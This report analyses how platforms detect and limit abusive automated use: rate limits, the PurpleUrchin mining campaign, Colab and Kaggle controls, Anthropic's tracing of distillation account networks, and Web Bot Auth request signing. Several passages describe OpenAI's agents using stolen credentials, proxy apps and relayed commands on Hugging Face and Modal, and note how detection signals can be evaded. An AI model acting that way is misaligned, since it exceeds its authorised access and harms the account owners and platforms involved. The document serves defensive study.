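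A serverless provider such as Modal would naturally limit containers and spending. A customer limited to c containers at once can use at most ct container-hours in t hours, however many requests they send. For example, a cap of ten containers allows 240 container-hours a day. A spending cap of S dollars at a price of p dollars per container-hour allows S/p container-hours, and it also protects customers if someone else uses their stolen credentials.

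Hugging Face has a similar limit on ZeroGPU, which lends graphics processors to apps on its site. Each user has a daily quota of processor time. According to Hugging Face's changelog, PRO users have been able to buy more since April, at $1 for ten minutes. Mass use is still possible, but it is expensive for an operator paying with its own money.

None of these caps would have done much to stop OpenAI's agents from using the container on Modal. The customer had already started it, and relaying commands and stolen files takes little computing power. Caps on containers or spending are useful against cryptocurrency mining and large training jobs, which need a lot of processor time.

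### Limits on risky actions

Some actions, such as publishing a dataset, creating an access token or starting a small job, use few of Hugging Face's resources but can endanger other people. A platform can give these actions their own limits, as Hugging Face does for commits and new repositories. Most users rarely need to create ten access tokens in an hour, so a low cap would inconvenience few of them.

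Such caps work best against operators who need volume, such as spammers. A cap has to be very low to stop a patient operator. OpenAI's agents made about 13,000 edits to DSEwiki in their busiest week there, or about 77 an hour. A cap of 128 an hour would have allowed that rate even from a single account.

A platform can also set lower limits for new accounts and raise them after weeks of normal use. This makes it slower and more expensive to open accounts in bulk. But OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials, so they also benefited from those accounts' age and good record. An operator can also avoid the lower limits by opening accounts early and letting them age.

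Limits on new write access would have hindered the agents more. A platform could detect when a token that has only downloaded files starts to publish them, or when it first publishes from an unfamiliar network, and hold the change until the owner confirms it. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 26 May agents made a first commit to Hugging Face at 20:04 UTC and requested a new private dataset at 20:15. They started a proxy app at 20:49 and another, from a second account, at 21:08. Four changes in about an hour would not trigger any limit designed for developers, but the tokens' owners had probably never published from OpenAI's network.

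Requiring confirmation would also delay honest users. A researcher who rents a different machine each day publishes from a new network each time, and nobody is awake to confirm what a nightly script publishes. Hugging Face could reduce these interruptions by exempting automation that it can verify in another way. Since June, according to its changelog, automated build systems have been able to publish to the Hub using proof of identity from the build system instead of a stored access token. If legitimate automation has this alternative, a long-lived personal token that suddenly publishes from a new location is more suspicious.

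Refused requests are also worth counting. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys during the intrusion. That is a tiny number next to 17,613 actions, but ordinary programs should seldom request keys they aren't allowed to have. A rule that cut off a client and alerted staff after a few refusals could have taken effect long before any limit on total requests. It would have to ignore common mistakes, such as a user mistyping a token.

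### What limits cost honest users

Rate limits often block automation that the platform has no reason to stop. In a forum post called *Git clone and HTTP and Hub API limits*, a security researcher described getting 429 errors while studying weaknesses in the open-source software supply chain. The researcher had done similar work on other registries and couldn't find any documentation of Hugging Face's limits. The company has since published its main limits, but scanning the whole Hub for malicious files still looks much like trying to copy it.

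Hugging Face says the most common reason for a 429 error is that the user hasn't sent an access token, and advises users to pass one to every library or application that downloads from the Hub. This makes counting fairer but puts tokens in more places where they can leak. In *Too Many Requests Error When Accessing Hugging Face API Without Authentication*, Mikhail explained that his team left tokens out of its automated tests for security reasons and hit the anonymous limit. That was a sensible precaution, given how OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens in May and July. A token that can only read public files would be a reasonable compromise, since a thief could do little with it except use up the request allowance.

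People can also trigger rate limits meant for machines. GitLab introduced new limits for its free plan on 19 October. PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) describes a developer who was running more than twenty agent sessions through one GitLab account. When he got 429 errors, he assumed the agents were to blame, but he traced the requests and found that the agents had been idle all night. He had opened several code reviews in quick succession, and each page made an estimated 25 to 35 further requests. His request count rose from 9 to 78 in ten seconds, and the error message gave the limit as 100 a minute.

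Platforms usually answer these complaints by selling larger allowances. Hugging Face advises users who need more to upgrade, and its largest published API allowance is 100 times that of a free account. Modular asks customers who often reach their limits to contact it about raising them. Paid plans and negotiated quotas let a company run thousands of legitimate agents without posing as many small customers. They also give the platform a billing record and a contact when an agent causes problems.

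This works well for companies but less well for volunteers and academics, whose projects may need many requests and have no budget. Hugging Face has a separate plan for academic institutions, and between November 2025 and August 2026 it raised that plan's API allowance from 2,500 to 3,000 requests and its download allowance from 12,000 to 20,000. Independent security researchers may not belong to such an institution, so a platform that wants outsiders to find malicious models would have to grant some free exemptions.

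A paid account is also more useful to a thief, because a token stolen from an Enterprise Plus member comes with a far larger allowance than a free account's, along with access to whatever the token can change. Hugging Face used to require organisations to define their IP ranges to get its largest allowance. This may have reduced the risk if Hugging Face gave the allowance only to requests from those ranges.

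Large customers can limit the damage by giving each automated task its own identity. In June, Hugging Face introduced service accounts, which belong to an Enterprise organisation instead of a person and use tokens restricted to what each task needs. The developer on GitLab had started giving each agent role its own account the afternoon before he traced the requests, hoping to stop the errors. The agents turned out not to be the cause, but he still thought the change was right because sharing one account had made it hard to tell which agent had done what. Separate accounts give an operator more allowances, but when one organisation openly owns them, the platform can still add up their requests and revoke one agent's token without shutting down the rest.

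## Free computing power at notebook and code hosts

A cap on each account does little if an operator can keep opening accounts. Hosts that give away computing time had this problem with cryptocurrency miners well before AI agents were common. Mining needs little besides processor time, so a miner can profit from even small free allowances by collecting thousands of them.

### The PurpleUrchin campaign

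GitHub gives free users some time each month on its machines to build and test software whenever the code changes. Heroku, which hosts web apps, and Buddy, another build service, also had free offers. In October 2022 the security company Sysdig reported that someone was opening accounts in bulk at all three and using them to mine cryptocurrency. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, named the campaign PurpleUrchin. Ordinary scripts, with no language model involved, registered each account, created a repository, started the mining jobs and saved the account's access token for later.

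Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 900 at Buddy and 2,000 at Heroku. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected over 250 gigabytes of the campaign's own data and counted more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them at Heroku, though over a longer period. The campaign evidently continued after Sysdig published its account names and server addresses in October 2022. According to Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, the scripts were opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute at their peak that November.

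GitHub capped each account at 2,000 minutes a month, according to Morin, but did not cap the total across accounts. Three new accounts a minute provide 6,000 free machine-minutes every minute, enough to keep 6,000 machines running continuously. Five a minute would be enough for 10,000. The campaign probably never ran that many machines, since the peak rate may not have lasted and GitHub may have closed accounts before they used up their time.

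Sysdig estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other hosts $7 to $10. To earn $137, the miners would have needed several thousand accounts and about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing time. Mining at that rate was worthwhile only because the miners weren't paying for the machines.

Sysdig found the campaign when its analysis software flagged suspicious behaviour in a container image on Docker Hub. The image's long, obscure name also made the researchers curious, and they found more than 130 related images and the accounts that ran them. Neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 reported whether GitHub or Heroku had already noticed the campaign. Morin saw some of the GitHub repositories disappear, but couldn't tell whether GitHub or the miners had removed them.

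GitHub could have found some of the accounts by their usernames. Most of the usernames Sysdig published combine "web", "app" and "linux", followed by long strings of eights, sevens and fours. This method would have stopped working when the scripts later switched to random names.

### What Colab and Kaggle allow

Notebook hosts offer free use of more valuable machines than GitHub did, since a free notebook can come with a GPU. Google Colab rations these machines by favouring people who are actively programming, according to its *Frequently asked questions* as of April 2026. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, relies more on fixed quotas and phone verification.

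The Kaggle Book's *Working and Learning with Kaggle Notebooks* quotes the session limits from Kaggle's documentation, and a 2023 University of Notre Dame course page gives the idle limit. The most recent figure for the weekly GPU allowance comes from *Google Colab Alternatives* (2026) by Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. According to Packt's *Getting the most out of Notebooks*, the allowance can change from week to week.

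| | Google Colab | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| Longest session | 12 hours; up to 24 on the Pro+ plan | 12 hours; 9 on a TPU, Google's own AI chip |
| Idle limit | Unpublished and variable | One hour for interactive sessions; none for batch runs |
| Free GPU time | Unpublished and variable | About 30 hours a week |
| What the user must provide | A Google account; a Google Payments account for paid plans | A verified phone number to use a GPU or reach the internet; no payment card |

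Google bans some uses of Colab for everyone and others only for free users. In the April 2024 version of its rules, it barred all users from mining cryptocurrency, cracking passwords, running denial-of-service attacks, making deepfakes, hosting files, sharing files peer to peer, connecting to remote proxies and using several accounts to get around its limits. Free users also couldn't control the machine remotely, replace the notebook with another interface, train chess programs or run workers for a distributed computing project. Google kept this division in 2026, and users can still lift the extra restrictions by buying computing time.

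The extra restrictions are about cost more than harm. A chess program hurts nobody, but it can run unattended on a subsidised GPU all night. Google tells users that it will let some sessions matching the restricted descriptions keep running, because it tries to support as much as it reasonably can.

Google won't explain how it detects abuse because, it says, people who want the free machines would use the information. A user on the forum for rclone, a program that copies files between storage services, described being cut off from Colab twice in one day for running code that the free tier didn't allow (*Google Colab - Runtime disconnected*). The user had copied files from one cloud service to another on Colab before without trouble and didn't know what had changed. The notice included a way to report a mistake.

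Before that stage, Google may only warn users. When it banned deepfakes in 2022, it warned people who ran the program DeepFaceLab that they might be running forbidden code and could lose some access in the future, according to The Paypers' *Google banks AI systems used to generate deepfakes on Colab*.

molab, a smaller notebook host run by marimo, has stricter written penalties. Under *molab restrictions on use* (2026), marimo may ban an account without notice for mining, reselling computing time or exposing the machine to outside traffic. The user then has 14 days to appeal before marimo permanently deletes the account and its data. The penalty for running non-interactive jobs is milder, as marimo may end the notebook without warning. The rule on outside traffic would have covered the open application at Modal that OpenAI's agents used in July, and marimo could have applied it without recognising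 that an agent was involved.

### Official access for agents

Google now invites other companies' agents to use Colab. On 17 March 2026 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. According to *Announcing the Colab MCP Server* (Mew, 2026), any agent that supports the standard can write and run notebook cells and install software. Mew gave safety as one reason, since people may not want an autonomous agent running code on their own computers. The user has to open a notebook in a browser first, and can then watch the agent work or take over.

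On 5 June, Google announced a second tool, the Colab command-line program, which does not need a browser. It works with any agent that can use a terminal, and Google named Claude Code and Codex in the announcement. The program includes an instruction file for agents. In Google's example, an agent starts a machine with a GPU, installs packages, runs a script that fine-tunes a small language model, downloads the result and shuts the machine down.

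This is hard to reconcile with a free tier meant for people at their keyboards. According to Google's *Colab CLI*, the program runs a background process that stops Colab from closing an idle machine, even with no browser tab open. It can also open a terminal on the remote machine, much like the remote control that Google barred for free users in 2024. Google may reserve some of this for paying customers, or may have relaxed the rules since April. Either way, an unattended session is no longer good evidence that someone is evading the rules, because Google supplies the software that keeps it running.

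Kaggle has also opened up to automated use. Its command-line program can update a notebook, run it and fetch the output. A directory listing, *Kaggle MCP*, describes an official MCP server that covers notebooks, datasets and competitions. Since June, coding agents have been able to write and run tests of AI models on Kaggle from a developer's computer, according to Google's *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless*.

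In nearly all these cases the agent works through its user's account. Google can presumably tell that a request came from the command-line program instead of a browser, but this identifies only the software, not the operator, as with Hugging Face's tags.

Kaggle runs an exam for AI agents in which, according to its instructions, an agent registers as an agent, needs no Kaggle account and gets its own key. A summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) describes the exam as an experimental first version, launched the week before. The key lets an agent take the exam and appear on a leaderboard, but it doesn't let the agent rent a GPU. Still, the exam shows that a host can register agents separately from people.

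### How a host recognises mining

A host can look for mining without knowing anything about the customer, starting with processor load, which it has to measure anyway to share out its machines. A miner repeats the same short calculation for as long as it can, so its processors tend to run near full load throughout. Building software usually keeps processors busy for only a few minutes. Training a model can keep a GPU busy for hours, but the job also has to read data and save its progress. Google evidently tracks GPU use in each Colab session, because it notifies users who have reserved a GPU and aren't using it.

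The number of machines is also a clue. Each PurpleUrchin run on GitHub started at least 30 copies of the mining container, and in a later version that Unit 42 studied, each run had 64 jobs. Software projects sometimes run that many tests at once, but Morin found that these repositories held only instructions for starting containers and no software to build.

Hosts can also check outbound connections. Most miners work in a pool, a group that divides the calculations among its members and shares the proceeds. The mining software has to contact the pool to get work and return results, and many pools have publicly known addresses that a host can watch for or block. PurpleUrchin avoided this check by sending its traffic through its own relays. But Sysdig listed only five control addresses for the whole campaign, so a host that compared destinations across accounts might have seen many supposedly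 unrelated customers connecting to the same few machines.

The host can also compare running programs with a list of known miners, either by name or by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The most common miner is XMRig, and listing it alone would catch many careless users. PurpleUrchin used a less familiar program, and Morin thinks the miners chose their obscure coins partly because the software was harder to spot. Any change to a file also changes its hash, so a modified miner no longer matches by hash. Colab's deepfake ban seems to have relied on a similar list, because some deepfake code triggered the warning and some didn't.

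Last, a notebook host can check for signs of a person, such as typing, clicking, scrolling and rerunning cells. A notebook that keeps its processor busy for ten hours with no such signs deserves a closer look, although it may only be a training run left going overnight. Kaggle avoids this ambiguity by offering batch runs, which are meant to run unattended, and limiting their length.

None of these signs is enough alone, but together they work quite well against mining. Although a miner can hide some of them, it has to keep calculating and reporting results, and it earns less if it slows down to look normal.

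Hosts can also prevent mining without detecting it. A Kaggle notebook has no internet access until the user verifies a phone number, so a miner running in it can't get work from a pool or return results. This restriction also affects the many legitimate notebooks that need the internet.

### Why the same method misses agents

An agent doesn't have to run any particular calculation on the host's machine. The language model that makes the decisions usually runs on the model developer's servers, and the host only receives commands. The load, connections and programs therefore depend on the task. In Google's fine-tuning example, the host would see common Python packages, a busy GPU and a download at the end, just as it would if a human developer had typed the commands.

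The way code is written might hint that an agent is at work, but developers who use a coding assistant now produce the same pattern. An agent may run a cell, hit an error, rewrite the cell in seconds and try again, many times over. Google's assistant, which is built into Colab, can plan a task with several steps and, once the user approves the plan, run the code, correct its own mistakes and change the plan as it goes. Even a detector that recognised this behaviour perfectly would flag ordinary Colab users along with outside agents.

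Workload detection therefore remains useful against agents only when they do something the host forbids for all users. An agent that mines cryptocurrency looks like any other miner. One that cracks passwords also loads the processor heavily, and one that attacks other sites must send them traffic.

### Puzzles, phone numbers and cards

A host that can't recognise unwanted customers from their activity can try to make bulk sign-up unprofitable by raising the cost of opening an account. Sysdig's estimates imply that PurpleUrchin earned about two cents a month from each free GitHub account, since each provided $15 of computing and mining earned $137 for every $103,000 of computing used. A sign-up test that cost three cents to pass would have made mining there lose money.

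The test that GitHub used in 2022 asked visitors to pick out a picture, and Unit 42 found that the scripts answered it with simple image processing. Unit 42 didn't measure how often this worked, but the number of accounts suggests that it worked often enough.

The same account could be worth up to $15 a month to an agent's operator who wants to train a model or run experiments, because they would otherwise have to rent the machine. By that estimate, a barrier has to cost about 750 times as much to deter the operator as to deter a miner.

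Puzzles have become easier for machines. Two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested in 2026 could solve one, so a host can no longer assume that whoever solves its puzzle is a person. But a sign-up form may also check the email address and the network, and the puzzle still adds a little to the cost of each account, which is a reason to keep it where the free allowance is small.

Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk. Kaggle gives each account 30 free GPU-hours a week, so an operator needs six accounts to keep one GPU busy for all 168 hours of the week, and 560 accounts to keep a hundred busy. If Kaggle accepts each number only once, the operator must buy 560 phone numbers, at more than two cents each. fast.ai's *Kaggle*, a page for students on a machine learning course, mentions the phone check as a single step before using a GPU, so it takes most honest users about a minute.

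Phone checks can also block legitimate users. In *URGENT & FORMAL COMPLAINT*, a student on a Google course about AI agents reported that they could not turn on internet access in a Kaggle notebook because the phone check kept saying the session had expired. The assignment was due the next day. A host that uses a phone check has to provide a quick way around it when it breaks, and abusers can then try to exploit that exception.

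Unit 42 found unpaid bills on some of PurpleUrchin's accounts, the largest it mentions being $190, and concluded that the miners had used fake or stolen cards. They ran up charges and left before the bill arrived. This tactic works only if the host collects payment after providing the computing. Colab is less exposed because it sells computing time as a prepaid balance, although a stolen card can still buy the first one. A customer who uses up the balance goes back to the free tier's rules.

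All three checks happen when someone opens or upgrades an account, so they don't apply to an agent that starts work in an account its user verified years ago. The agents Google is inviting into Colab normally work in such accounts. The phone number or card can still help the host link accounts later, which matters because PurpleUrchin's scripts changed their network address for each new account.

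## Anthropic's search for networks of linked accounts

A platform that can't block bulk sign-ups can still look for linked accounts, as Anthropic did. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The three developers were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, they used the answers for distillation, training one model on the output of another. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing systems on Claude's output without permission.

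### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It didn't say how many accounts each company had used, except that Moonshot had used hundreds. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could reach in a few days. None of the three companies had replied publicly or to reporters when TechInformed covered the accusations.

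Anthropic describes this as bulk harvesting with prepared prompts, which a script can do. Many of the prompts concerned coding and tool use, because the companies wanted to train models that could work as agents, but Anthropic does not describe any agent choosing what to collect or opening accounts by itself. The companies got access through resellers that ran the fraudulent accounts. The case is still useful for understanding agents, because Anthropic had to identify accounts with the same operator, regardless of whether a person, a script or a model was sending the requests.

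### How accounts lead back to one operator

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. It interpreted this as load balancing, in which an operator spreads work over many accounts to get more done and attract less attention. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and other traces of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers behaving the same way on their own platforms.

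An invented example with five accounts shows why a cluster can stand out when its members don't.

| Account | Requests a day | Card | Connection | When requests arrive | Usual prompt |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | Home, Ohio | Bursts at 09:00 and 15:00 | Data analysis |
| B | 35 | 1 | Cloud host X | Bursts at 09:00 and 15:00 | Data analysis |
| C | 45 | 2 | Cloud host X | Bursts at 09:00 and 15:00 | Data analysis |
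| D | 40 | 3 | Home, Texas | Bursts at 09:00 and 15:00 | Data analysis |
| E | 400 | 4 | Cloud host X | All day | Customer support |

A limit of 100 requests a day would catch only account E, which is a shop's support software. The other four look like light users, but A and B pay with the same card, B and C use the same host, and all four send variations of one prompt at the same times. Only timing and prompts link D to the rest. Together, 500 accounts like these four would send about 20,000 requests a day for the same narrow kind of answer. A rule that linked accounts by network alone would miss A and D and wrongly include the shop.

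Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Coincidental matches are a problem because a platform has so many pairs of accounts to compare. A platform with n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 billion for 100,000 accounts. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some trait, the platform will find about 5,000 false matches. Requiring a match on a second trait would remove many of these but not all, because traits are often correlated. Colleagues may share a payment card, an office network and working hours, and unrelated customers who use the same open-source tool may all send its built-in prompt.

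Correctly linking a group of accounts doesn't reveal who runs them. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the information that accompanies a request, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It didn't publish the metadata, so outsiders can't judge how close the matches were. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. That alone is weak evidence, since many legitimate customers also try a new model on its first day.

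### When a reseller stands in between

Resellers make it harder to identify the operator because their accounts can serve many customers. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. The accounts are spread across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms that offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with requests from unrelated customers.

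Shared cards and addresses may therefore lead only to the reseller. Anthropic later found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. It needed evidence from the requests to tell these customers apart.

A single account can also hide many customers. An account that Anthropic investigated over a grant application for virus research turned out to belong to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Counting accounts would underestimate the number of customers in this case and overestimate it in the harvesting networks, which used thousands of accounts.

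### The networks after the bans

In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise harvesting and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It began giving other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities technical indicators that might help them recognise the same network. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Sharing is useful because a network that spreads its requests over several companies may look small to each of them.

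The harvesting continued. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in a letter to two US senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures and named more companies, including Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

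| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---:|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | No figure |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
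| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | More than 1,500 |

The exchange figures are minimums. They cover periods of different lengths, and Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic, so the increase since February doesn't measure how much the harvesting grew. But the three companies Anthropic named in February were all still getting Claude's output by some route. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

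A limit on each account's requests would achieve little against these networks. On its busiest day, Alibaba's network made nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, or about one every 100 seconds per account. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts carried almost 300,000 requests in ten days, fewer than six per account per day, and a limit low enough to stop them would also stop most paying customers.

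Some of the later traffic was also harder to recognise by its prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. These prompts varied widely because many different customers wrote them. DeepSeek selected requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code, so some of this traffic came from real agents, although DeepSeek's software decided where to send it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it had no harvesting accounts of its own to link. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

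Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a whole network of accounts instead of banning the accounts one at a time. It can also require customers to prove their identity if they show signs of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also made Claude's answers less useful for training, for instance by having Claude give a summary of its reasoning. Zhipu gave up trying to harvest one type of skill from Anthropic's Fable model because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

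### The cost of a wrong link

A customer wrongly linked to a network can lose an account because of what strangers did. The networks also use stolen API keys, so a ban may fall on the customer whose key was stolen. Anthropic's February post gives no error rate and no count of customers who got their accounts back.

In September, three US security agencies advised AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected harvesters, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Unlike a ban, this measure is hard for a customer to notice, let alone appeal. An honest customer caught by it might get worse answers for months and blame the model.

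Comparing prompts also reduces customers' privacy, because the platform has to keep and analyse what they write. Some services offer to retain none of it, and Anthropic found that one banned group had used such a service to hide its requests. Anthropic's investigation also exposed people who had never chosen to use Claude. Its September report describes an engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's model and submitted internal code and live passwords from several companies. Moonshot had forwarded the material, but Anthropic then examined it and described it publicly.

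Anthropic competes with the companies it named, so it has a commercial interest in these accusations. In its June letter, it complained about cheaper Chinese rivals and asked for penalties for distillation, according to *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026). It also asked for clearer antitrust rules, which would make it easier for competitors to share information. In February, it had used its findings to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

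Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, said the claims were meant to hold back China's AI industry. In July, China's commerce ministry rejected a separate American accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

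Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's account. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the US agencies' advisory named six Chinese companies. However, Anthropic had been giving its findings to the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the same evidence. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese researchers had openly described training models on American models' answers. Alibaba's researchers, for example, used OpenAI's models in a paper from April 2025. This makes the motive plausible but doesn't show who ran the fake accounts. It seems well supported that large reseller networks exist, but the attribution to particular companies depends mostly on records that only Anthropic and its partners can check.

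### Linking a group of agents

A platform has the same problem when one operator's agents work through many accounts. In July, OpenAI's agents had credentials for 14 Hugging Face users, and a rule applied to each account separately would have treated the agents as 14 customers. Shared addresses and warnings from other companies can link accounts whether a script or an agent is using them. Payment details help if the operator opened the accounts, but are misleading if the operator stole them, because each card then belongs to a different innocent person.

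Timing is a less reliable sign of linked accounts with agents than with scripts. A script can send requests from a hundred accounts in the same second. Agents that start together soon send requests at different times, because their models take different amounts of time over each step. Their runs may still start and end together, especially if the operator shuts down all its agents at once, as apparently happened on DSEwiki.

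Near-identical prompts are the evidence least likely to help hosting platforms detect linked agents. They exposed the harvesters, who wanted many answers of the same kind, but an operator could give a hundred agents a hundred different tasks, and their prompts might have nothing in common. A model hub also usually doesn't receive the prompts, only the resulting searches, downloads and uploads.

The hub can still look for resources that the agents share, such as the public dataset that passed commands to the captured servers at Hugging Face. Research teams also share repositories, but they often belong to a common organisation on the hub, which makes them easier to exclude. Agents with entirely separate tasks may never share a resource.

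The company that hosts the agents' language model could see that a hundred sessions with different prompts all run under one customer's account, while the hub sees which accounts the agents use there. By comparing times and network addresses, the two companies might link accounts that neither could link alone. But they would have to exchange data about many customers who had done nothing wrong, which would be harder to justify than sharing indicators from a network that one of them has already investigated.

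## Web Bot Auth, a protocol for agents that sign their requests

Anthropic had to use payment cards, network addresses and prompts to work out which accounts shared an operator. An operator willing to identify itself can spare a platform this work by signing its agents' requests using a protocol called Web Bot Auth. The operator publishes a key on its website, and any platform can use it to check that a request came from someone who holds the matching secret key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, but few other agents do.

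### How an agent signs a request

The protocol applies RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web messages, to automated traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies which parts of a request an agent has to sign and how a platform finds the key. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

The operator first generates a pair of keys. It creates signatures with the private key, which stays on its machines. The public key can only check signatures, and the operator publishes it on its website in a file called a key directory. The file has the same path on every operator's site, so platforms know where to look.

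In each request, the agent must sign the name of the site it is contacting and the address of its key directory. It can also sign the path of the page, the method (whether it is fetching something or changing it) and other headers. The agent writes these parts out as lines of text, adds a line with the creation time, the expiry time and an identifier for the key, and signs the whole text with the private key.

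Here an agent asks a fictional model hub for information about a dataset. The example shortens the long random strings and omits the "https" prefix from the key directory's address.

```
GET /api/datasets/rainfall HTTP/1.1
Host: hub.example
Signature-Agent: bot="agents.example"
Signature-Input: bot=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="bot");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
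    keyid="k3Vd...";nonce="8fQz...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: bot=:mJ4x...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The site where the operator publishes its public keys |
| `"@method" "@authority" "@path"` | The agent has signed the method (GET), the hub's name and the path of the dataset |
| `"signature-agent";key="bot"` | It has also signed the address of its key directory, so nobody can swap in another operator's |
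| `created`, `expires` | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, which tells the hub which key to use |
| `nonce` | An optional random value for this request only |
| `tag` | Marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

When the request arrives, the hub downloads the key directory and finds the key that matches `keyid`. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the key to check the signature against that text. If somebody had changed the path on the way, the rebuilt text would differ from the text the agent signed, and the check would fail. The hub can keep the key for later requests instead of downloading the directory every time.

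Meunier and Major advise platforms to distinguish three results. A request is verified if the signature is good, invalid if it is bad or out of date, and unverified if the platform couldn't get the key. Platforms should treat an unverified request like an unsigned one, since the operator's website may be down.

The hub has to match the key to the address where it was published. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key on their own site, wait for the hub to store it, and then send a request signed with that key but naming OpenAI's directory. A hub that looked up keys only by `keyid` would attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the hub would never contact its site.

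The download is also risky because a stranger chooses the address. A client could name an address inside the hub's own network and use the hub to reach systems that outsiders can't. Hubs therefore need to refuse internal addresses and limit download size.

### What expiry and nonces prevent

Anyone who obtains a signed request, for example from a proxy's logs, can send it again. If the agent signed only the required parts of the request, the signature is valid for any request to the same site until it expires, so an attacker could copy it from a download request and attach it to a deletion request.

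If an agent signs the method and path, a copied signature works only for the same action on the same page. To cover uploaded content, the agent must also add a hash of the content and sign it. Meunier and Major don't require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages. A model hub that accepts uploads from agents would have good reason to require it.

The expiry time limits how long a copied request works. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare's guide for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, suggests that a minute is often enough. A nonce can stop even a quick replay, because the platform refuses any value it has already seen. The platform has to store each nonce until the signature expires. At 1,000 signed requests a second, that means 60,000 nonces if signatures last a minute and 86.4 million if they last a day. All of its servers also have to share the record,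 or an attacker could send copies to two servers at once. Cloudflare recommends nonces but, as of August 2026, did not check them, so it relied on short expiry times.

A stolen private key is a bigger problem because the thief can sign new requests. The protocol has no way to revoke a key. The operator can remove it from the directory, but each platform keeps accepting it until the platform's stored copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's example. Still, a private key is harder to steal than an access token because the agent never has to send it to anyone.

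### Comparison with names and address lists

| | User-agent string | Published address list | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an impostor needs | Only the name | A machine at one of the addresses | The private key |
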